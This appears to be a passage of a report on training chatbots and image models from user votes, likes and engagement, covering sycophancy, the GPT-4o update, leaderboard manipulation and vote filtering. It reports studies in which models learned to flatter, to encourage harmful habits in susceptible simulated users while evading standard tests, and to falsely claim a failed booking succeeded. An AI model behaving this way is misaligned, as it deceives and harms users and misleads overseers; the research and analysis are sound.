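An engagement loop starts when a company trains its model on these signals. Suppose the users of a companion app like flattering replies slightly more often than frank ones. The company trains a reward model to predict likes, then trains the chatbot to give replies that score higher, so the chatbot flatters more. Some users enjoy this, but others find it tiresome and delete the app. The next round of likes comes only from the people who stayed, so flattery looks more popular than before in the data the company trains on next.

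The loop can distort the data even if nobody's taste changes. Imagine 100 users, half of whom like flattery. In each round, 90% of the users who like flattery stay, but only 60% of the others do.

| Round | Users who like flattery | Other users | Share of votes from users who like flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 18 | 69% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 10.8 | 77% |

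If everyone votes equally often, people who like flattery cast 77% of the votes after three rounds. If they choose the flattering answer 80% of the time and the others choose it 30% of the time, its share of the votes rises from 55% to 69%, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry model rises from 0.20 to 0.78. The company would see an improving product even though it had lost more than half of its users.

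New users can slow this down. If the app replaces everyone who leaves, and half of the newcomers like flattery, people who like flattery make up 67% of users after three rounds. Their share eventually settles at 80%, because they stay four times as long as the others on average (ten rounds compared with two and a half).

Newcomers may not be so balanced, because people often join an app that suits people like them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulates a platform where each new user is more likely to come from the larger group. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), this reinforces the loop, and one group can come to dominate even if the population starts out balanced. In the example, if newcomers match the people who stayed, the share is again 77% after three rounds and keeps rising towards 100%.

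The example also keeps the staying rates fixed, but a real chatbot would flatter more in each round. If the other users' staying rate fell from 60% to 50% and then to 40%, people who like flattery would cast 86% of the votes after three rounds.

Users react to bad answers, though one bad answer has only a small effect. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, studied about 14,000 smartphone users of a voice assistant. Reviewers judged one randomly chosen reply per user. A day later, people who had received an unhelpful reply were about 3 percentage points less likely to have used the assistant again than similar people who had received a helpful one. The difference faded within about a week.

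Xiu and colleagues also followed 5,000 users over six months and found that people learned to ask for what the assistant could handle. An engagement loop can therefore change the requests in the data as well as the people making them, and the success rate in a company's logs can rise because users have given up on difficult requests.

### Counting a longer chat as approval

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers trained reward models on users' behaviour instead of paid judgements. One label counted a reply as good if the user kept chatting after it. Another counted it as bad if the user pressed the button for a new reply. A third label combined the two.

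The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. To test the reward models, the team randomly assigned each new user one of the three or none, and followed the users for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the users without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
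|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Asking for a new reply is closer to an explicit judgement, because the user has read the first reply and rejected it. In their summary, Irvine and colleagues report that conversations became up to 70% longer and link this to a rise of over 30% in retention. But in the experiment that measured both, the version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%.

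Conversation length also depends on things other than what the reply says. When the team added a second of delay, conversations became 3% shorter. A developer who compares a fast model with a slow one by conversation length is partly measuring the difference in speed.

Some of the longest chats are harmful to the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusions. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations among unusual users, so they don't show that such messages kept people chatting, but a model trained on chat length could still receive a high reward for them.

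In its experiment, Chai used the reward model to choose among replies but kept the chatbot that wrote them the same, so the engagement loop was incomplete. Chai planned to retrain both in turn on new conversations. It also didn't ask users in the experiment whether they were glad to have spent longer in the app.

### Training on hearts

Meta trained a chatbot on an engagement signal. Users of its Meta AI assistant can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

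The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They combined it with two reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then randomly assigned each user a model trained with no weight on hearts, a small weight or a larger one. Each group sent at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Small weight | Larger weight |
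|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval should probably be wider, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

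The farewells show how training can amplify a weak pattern. People often add a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training with the larger weight, the model used "bye" almost four times as often, and in some conversations it repeated goodbyes to a user who was typing nonsense. Both models trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

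Han and colleagues write that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and a drop in safety scores. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. The smaller weight did less harm, and the team considered it a healthy balance.

The most visible change was a warmer, bubblier tone. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the model also agreed with users' mistakes more often. It may have, since training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite.

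Meta was more cautious with hearts and likes in its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025. After each release, the team collected new conversations and trained the next version on them. This is a complete engagement loop, although the main reward came from paid annotators who chose the more engaging reply.

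Seven of the eight released versions increased use in week-long randomised tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much people did if they used them at all. The models also got better at staying in character, so training for engagement doesn't make everything else worse.

Depth can rise just because light users leave. If 50 people send ten messages each and 50 send two, the average is six. If 20 of the light users stop, the average among the rest is seven, though nobody has sent more. A company that reported only depth could easily mistake this for users sending more messages. The most successful versions also increased breadth, so the departure of light users is probably not the main explanation for their results.

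Nie and colleagues found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and rarely gave one to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later. The team therefore used predicted likes only to help choose training examples, not to reward the model directly.

Paid judgements didn't prevent every problem. A reward model trained on conversations from the app scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 71% of the time. But depth fell by 2.9% when real users tried the new version, and the chatbot had begun to overuse emojis. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting the reward model's errors.

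Old judgements also lost value quickly. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from that batch 61% of the time. On the October batch, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Adding the October data to its training raised this to 64%. An app that keeps changing its model therefore needs new comparisons, which it can collect only from the users who remain.

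### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

The best-known failure linked to user feedback occurred in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the app's main model at the time, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

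The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates the effects. The case is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

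OpenAI's pre-release checks failed to catch the problem. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But OpenAI had just added thumbs ratings to training, so a model that had learned to win them by flattering users would pass this test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because the users' response was positive.

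Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to experts' impressions, offer some early versions to volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

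These changes address the right problem, especially the decision to let testers overrule favourable numbers. But "long-term satisfaction" needs a definition. Asking people later whether an answer helped could correct for flattery, while counting who still uses ChatGPT a month later is another engagement signal.

### Flattering only the users who reward it

ChatGPT's flattery was easy to notice because so many people received it. A model could also learn to flatter only the people who respond to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another AI model playing the user.

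In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users tempted by harmful habits such as drug use. Some users were independent and rated good advice highly. Others were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

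Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are affected, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also mostly missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on those tests as the original.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim it had booked the ticket. The team then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip. In the therapy setting, adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the model's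 scores on the standard tests.

The simulations show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in real apps. The researchers wrote the rules for which behaviour earned a thumbs-up, and no real person took part. In the main experiments, the model also received clear clues to each user's character, although the targeting persisted in a version that did not explicitly describe users as gullible.

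A picture game that shows ready-made pairs is much less exposed to this risk. Its images are generated without information about who will vote, so they can't be tailored to a susceptible player. A chat app that stores past conversations has the information needed to tailor its replies to susceptible users.

### Does sycophancy come from preference data at all?

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences, but few had checked whether models were already sycophantic before that training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from example answers to instructions, and only then trains on preferences. The team used three tests to measure sycophancy before and after this last stage. The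 table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates or spares the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

In all nine cases, sycophancy before preference training was at least 92% of its level afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

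Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly the training data activated it. Example answers activated it about as strongly as preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers. But in all three families, the preferred answer in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected one. The preference data therefore favoured sycophancy somewhat, even where training on it didn't raise the test scores.

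The largest limitation is that many of the example answers were written by leading AI models that had already been trained on preference data. Some of the sycophancy that appeared before preference training may therefore have come from other companies' preference data. All three models tested were also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the votes, using an AI grader to rate how agreeable each answer was towards the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining 51.8%. In Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited annotators in five countries, the gap was 1.5 points.

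Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, because people often preferred it when the user was right. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differed most clearly when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as a mistaken judgement about who was to blame in a quarrel. For these claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's overall gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

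One possible reason is that Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own requests, and it is harder to prefer an answer that says you were in the wrong. Users of a companion app also judge answers to their own requests, so on this point Arena's figures are probably a better guide to such an app than Community Alignment's.

Models can also become more likely to agree with users without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

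The two 2026 papers make it unlikely that human preferences are the only source of sycophancy, or that people always reward it. A developer who removed every vote for a flattering answer would still have a sycophantic model. But neither paper tests engagement signals from a live app. Yang and colleagues studied published training data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied explicit comparisons without training a model on them. Their results don't contradict the evidence from Meta and OpenAI, because a model can start out sycophantic and become more so when a company rewards it for hearts or thumbs-ups.

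A direct test would train copies of one model on different signals from the same users. One copy would learn from side-by-side votes, another from likes and a third from return visits, while a fourth would be left unchanged for comparison. Researchers would then measure how often each copy agreed with false claims. A company with a large chat app could run this test before releasing any of the copies.

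### Asking again later

One way to tell useful answers from pleasant ones is to wait and see how they affect people. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode that trains for people's long-term well-being. It would reward results such as less regret and progress towards a goal, instead of approval at the end of each reply.

Delayed ratings are hard to train on. A user who regrets a decision a month later may have read 40 replies about it and talked to three friends, so the company can't tell which reply led to the regret. Few people will answer a follow-up question. Delayed ratings therefore work better for choosing between two versions of a model than for scoring single replies. If 2,000 users of each version answer, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points.

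A week after a user votes between two answers to a personal problem, an app could show both again in random order and ask which one they would rather have received. If the flattering answer won 60% of the first votes but only 48% of the later ones, the company should be wary of training on immediate votes about personal problems. It should ask only users who agreed to a follow-up, because some won't want an app to bring up a painful subject again.

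### Keeping a comparison group

A week-long test compares a new version only with the one before it, so it can miss a slow drift. If each of eight successive versions raises the share of flattering replies by 2 percentage points, no single test will look alarming, but the last version's share will be 16 points higher than the original's. A company can detect this by keeping a small random group of users, known as a holdout group, on an early version for several months. It can then ask the holdout group and users of the current version the same questions, including whether the chatbot corrects their mistakes, and compare the answers.

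*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows in a theoretical model that live tests can also give biased results, because the current system has already influenced which users remain to be tested. In the invented case, suppose the company tries a franker chatbot that keeps 60% of the people who like flattery and 90% of the others. Both chatbots would keep 75% of the original 100 users. But among the users left after three rounds, the franker one would keep 67% and the flattering one 83%, so the company would reject the franker one.

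Assigning new users to versions at random, as Chai did in its 30-day experiment, reduces this bias. The analysis should count everyone assigned to a version, including those who left on the first day. Some bias can remain even among new users, because an app known for flattery may attract people who want it.

### Asking the people who left

The most direct correction is to collect votes from former users too. In the invented case, 47 users remain after three rounds and 53 have left. Those who remain choose the flattering answer 69% of the time, while those who left would choose it 43% of the time. Weighting the two groups by size gives 55%, the same rate as for the original 100 users.

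The weighting used for age or country could have made this correction only if the app had recorded who liked flattery, whereas every app has data on who has left.

Former users are hard to reach, and those who reply may be the ones who left on good terms. The app can ask new users for permission to contact them if they leave, or show one optional comparison on the account deletion screen, but it should never make the comparison a condition of leaving. A small payment for judging 20 pairs would probably bring more replies, and it creates little incentive to flatter the company because these people have already decided to leave.

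## Filtering the votes, training on them and testing the result

A game's developer has to remove careless and dishonest votes while keeping those that reflect unusual tastes. After training a model on the remaining votes, the developer has to test whether it learned what people like or only how players of this game behave.

### How many test questions are enough?

Players who tap at random get half of two-choice test questions right on average, so many of them pass a short test. If the pass mark is four out of five, a random tapper has a 19% chance of passing, because six of the 32 equally likely ways to answer have at least four right answers. If it is 8 out of 10, the chance falls to 5.5%. The table shows how often three kinds of player would pass tests of different lengths.

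| Pass mark | Taps at random (50% right) | Guesses on a third of pairs (83% right) | Careful (90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 80% | 92% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 78% | 93% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 77% | 96% |

Ten questions are usually enough to screen out most players who tap at random. If one player in five taps at random and the rest are careful, random tappers make up about 5% of those who pass the five-question test and 1.5% of those who pass the ten-question test.

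A longer test removes few of the players who guess on a third of the pairs. Raising the pass mark to 18 of 20 would remove two thirds of them, but also a third of the careful players. It is usually better to keep the players who guess and allow for their guesses in training.

Ten test questions are a small share of the answers in a game like Zhou's, where players gave 87 on average, but they would use up most of the 15 answers that a typical Rapidata voter gave. An app with short visits can spread the test over several days and hold back a player's votes until the player passes.

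Repeating a test can remove careful players through bad luck. If a game sets a new ten-question test five times, about 30% of careful players will fail at least once. If it requires 40 right answers out of 50 in total, 99% will pass. A running total takes longer to reveal that a player has stopped trying, so the game should also check the most recent answers.

Players can also fail because they don't know something, as when Zhou's prompts named obscure historical figures. Before deleting their votes, a collector should check whether the failures come mainly from one country, language or type of phone.

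### Why agreement is a bad filter

Some collectors also remove players who often disagree with the majority, which can remove the wrong people when the votes are preferences.

Suppose 70% of players like bright pictures and choose the brighter one 90% of the time. The other 30% like muted pictures and choose the brighter one 20% of the time. The brighter picture gets 69% of the votes and wins nearly every pair. Players who like bright pictures therefore agree with the majority 90% of the time, players who like muted ones agree 20% of the time, and players who tap at random agree 50% of the time.

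If the collector removes everyone who agrees less than 40% of the time, the data lose the minority taste but keep the random taps. The brighter picture's share rises from 69% to 90%, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry model rises from 0.80 to 2.20. A reward model trained on the remaining votes would predict that almost nobody likes muted pictures.

Showing the same pair twice with the sides swapped avoids this, because it compares players only with themselves.

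### Allowing for random votes in training

No filter catches every random vote. In the earlier example, random taps by 20% of voters turned a 75 to 25 preference into 70 to 30 and cut the score gap from 1.10 to 0.85. A developer can correct for this by adding the random votes to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(vote for A) = (1 − r) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) + r/2

Here r is the share of votes that are random, and half of those go to A. With r at 0.2 and a gap of 1.10, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1, or 0.70. A reward model trained with this formula on a 70 to 30 split therefore learns the true gap of 1.10.

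The change also limits how much one careless vote can affect training. If A leads by 5 and someone votes for B, the usual training penalty is 5.0. With r at 0.2, the penalty is 2.25, and it cannot exceed 2.30 however large A's lead.

The developer needs to estimate r separately, using test questions for example, because a 70 to 30 split looks the same whether some votes are random or 30% of people really prefer B. If attentive players get every test right and random tappers get half right, an overall accuracy of 90% means that r is 0.2. Honest mistakes by careful players will make this estimate too high. With r at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the model would correct the 70 to 30 split to 79 to 21 and overestimate the gap as 1.30. The developer can also calculate a separate r for each player from their test results.

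### False votes and fragile rankings

A ranking of closely matched models can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched several datasets for a small set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model.

| Dataset | Results in total | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
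| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses it moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. This is a worst case found by deliberate search, and removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The basketball result also shows that a ranking can be fragile because the top two are close, even when nobody disputes the scores.

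Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because it uses experts and carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, so the leader may simply be further ahead. The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are, which would let a collector give low-confidence votes less weight.

People who want to change a ranking can add false votes instead. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated the effect using an offline copy of Chatbot Arena with about 1.7 million votes. Roughly a thousand false votes could change the order near the top, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100. Min, Pang and colleagues ran another simulation on 1.7 million votes for *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) and found that hundreds of false votes could raise a model's rank. Neither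 team manipulated the real leaderboard, and Arena told the first team that it knew of no actual attempt to do so.

Arena already used bot detection, limits on each user's activity, and checks for suspicious voters. It also discarded votes from conversations in which a model's name appeared. After working with the researchers, it began adding logins and CAPTCHA tests, which are meant to tell people from software. These defences make false votes more expensive but can't stop someone who pays real people to vote. Honest visitors may also type different things when they have to log in, because they no longer feel anonymous.

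Like filtering by agreement, checking for suspicious voters can penalize honest people with unusual tastes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes calculating how likely a user's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user, and flagging the least likely 1%. This would flag about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary users, and a larger share of those with unusual tastes. A collector should respond to a flag with an extra check, such as a login, instead of deleting the votes.

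A collector can also publish how many false votes a result would survive. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) does this for pairs of models on Arena. If A leads B by 100 direct votes, the lead survives 99 forged votes for B. It survives only 49 flipped votes, because each one takes a vote from A and gives it to B. For one pair, the guaranteed numbers were 10% to 12% lower when the guarantee covered the voting process in general, not just the votes already cast.

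More votes help only if the leader is clearly ahead. The top model on Arena's text leaderboard led by 7 points in November 2026, which would put it only about 200 votes ahead after 10,000 direct comparisons.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Arena's data is valuable for training as well as ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few companies could use it to do well on Arena without improving their models in general. The study covered about 2 million comparisons of 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they began investigating after noticing that their model appeared less often than its rivals.

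Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on Arena's text site in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on its image-understanding site. Publishing only the best of many scores raises the expected result even if the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

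LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. This is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation in which they chose how much the versions differed. LMArena calculated that the benefit would be 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and that it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.

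LMArena's figure is plausible if luck is the only source of the gain. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equal models would score roughly 14 points too high. To gain much more than that, a company needs versions that voters actually prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the testing helps companies find those versions. Everyone gains if they are more useful, but if their answers are only longer or more cheerful, the gain may not extend beyond Arena.

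Companies also received very unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena accused the study of undercounting open models, which it put at 40.9% of the total. Most of the difference comes from definitions, because the study counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and the two groups together make 38.6%.

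A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it. One month's prompts help the company prepare its model for the next month, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how useful such data is, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three had the same number of training steps, but each took a different share of its examples from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own mix of instructions, maths, code and other languages. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

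| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy with the most Arena data won more than twice as often as the copy with none, but did slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data helps with similar prompts. It is weaker evidence that the improvement is useless elsewhere, because MMLU doesn't measure whether people find a chatbot's answers helpful. The copies also learned from example answers instead of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what the votes contributed.

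LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. The study cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's to justify using the test, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. Arena also reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. GPT-4o may therefore have favoured copies that had learned from answers by other OpenAI models.

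Retiring old models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. In their simulation of four models, the requests gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order, because its score reflected only the old task. A game that runs for months should therefore keep showing some of its older pictures or answers.

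Arena has adopted some of the study's recommendations. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models starting in June 2025, and all the votes behind the public leaderboard starting in July. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. But companies can still keep their unsuccessful scores private. In the 2026 rules, Arena also promises only "a fraction of the data", which may or may not include every leaderboard vote.

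### Learning from image votes and forum votes

Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset from 2023, was an early collection of volunteers' image votes used for training. Visitors to a web app typed a prompt and chose between two generated pictures, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model called PickScore. Later projects have used far more votes or tried to get more information from each one.

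*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes image reward models of this kind as expensive to train, hard to adapt and unclear in their criteria, and proposes scoring pictures against explicit written rules. Arena combined both approaches, training image generators on 5 million of its votes and a set of written criteria. In October 2026 it reported that one of these generators, based on the open model FLUX.2-dev, had reached second place on its image leaderboard. This is a strong result, but the voters who ranked the model came from the same site as the votes that trained it, so the ranking can't show whether people who don't use the site like its pictures as much.

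*Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, 2025) makes training less dependent on a reward model's raw scores. It estimates how often each picture would beat others from the original generator, averages these win rates, and trains the generator to match the differences between them. A picture with a 55% win rate then counts as only slightly better than one with 50%, even if its raw score is much higher.

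Forums can supply even more votes than arenas. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. They paired answers to the same question that had different vote totals, which produced about 15 million comparisons, and trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on them.

More data helped all the models spot answers that were well written but wrong or off the subject. On questions with a known right answer, such as maths problems, the largest model improved steadily and the smallest didn't improve at all. More forum data didn't improve any model on tests of subjective preference, including Arena votes. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum users and the people who judged answers for those tests like different things. For example, the reward models came to depend less on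 length during training, while Arena's voters still favoured longer answers. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the results on Arena votes considerably, but hardly changed those on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed written guidelines.

The models also learned the most common pattern first, which was that people prefer longer answers. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group rose slowly with more data. A developer with a few thousand game votes may therefore get a model that has learned little except "longer is better", and can detect this by measuring accuracy on the two groups separately.

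Forum votes can help such a developer. Wang and colleagues trained their largest forum-trained model further on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which is similar in size to Zhou's dataset. It predicted Arena votes correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a model trained without the forum votes. On maths answers, its accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 69.9% for the other model. The benefit was smaller when the second dataset had 800,000 comparisons, and some safety scores fell slightly.

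### Testing whether the model learned the game's habits

The first test is whether the reward model predicts votes that were left out of its training data. The developer should hold back all the votes of some players rather than a random selection of votes. With a random selection, the model can do well just by learning the habits of players whose other votes it was trained on.

An accuracy of 67% may be close to the best possible. If people split 75 to 25 on a typical pair, even a perfect model can predict only 75% of their votes, and if a fifth of the votes are random, the limit falls to 70%. Asking many people about the same pairs shows how close the model is to that limit.

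Good predictions don't show that the votes are worth learning from. To test that, the developer should generate answers or pictures with the model before and after training, and ask two groups to compare them without knowing which is which. One group should be new players of the game, and the other a panel recruited from the people the model is meant to serve. Both groups should see the same pairs and the same question, with no reward for either choice. The developer should also give both versions of the model a factual test.

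| New players prefer the trained model | Panel prefers the trained model | Factual accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 64% | Unchanged | The model learned something people also like outside the game |
| 65% | 50% | Unchanged | The model learned the players' habits or tastes |
| 65% | 64% | Falls by 5 points | Both groups like something that makes answers less accurate |
| 51% | 50% | Unchanged | Training had little effect |

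The gap between players and panel in the second row is the clearest sign that the model learned the game's habits. With 400 people in each group judging one pair each, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be chance. The cause may be the game's design or the kind of people who play it. To separate the two, the developer can weight the players' answers to match the panel by age, sex and country. If the gap remains, the game is a more likely cause, although players may still differ from the panel in ways nobody recorded. The developer can then check for particular habits, for example by asking the panel to compare only answers of similar length.

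A panel can't catch a mistake that its members share with the players. If both groups prefer confident answers, only the factual test will reveal that the model has become confidently wrong. Training on likes carries the same risk, as the fall in Meta's helpfulness scores suggests.

Visitors to Arena can now switch on a text ranking that combines votes with fact checks, based on more than 2 million labelled claims from its text and search conversations. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, a claim counts as factual if credible sources on the internet support it. The fact checks have a weight of 25% by default, which Arena says is enough to keep an inaccurate model from the top. A developer should also look at the votes and the fact checks separately, because a combined score can rise while accuracy falls.

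Developers of image models have fewer facts to check, but they can still verify whether a picture contains what the prompt requested. They can also test a reward model on judgements from outside the game. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,000 expert-judged pairs for each of four tasks, including generating and editing images. Experts may have different tastes from the public, so their judgements are better for finding clear errors than for replacing a panel.

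A final comparison tests whether the votes made any difference, a question Zhou's experiment left open. The developer trains another copy of the model on the same pairs but picks each winner at random. If the panel likes this copy as much as the one trained on real votes, the improvement came from the extra training rather than the players' choices.

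## New uses, withdrawal and payment after collection

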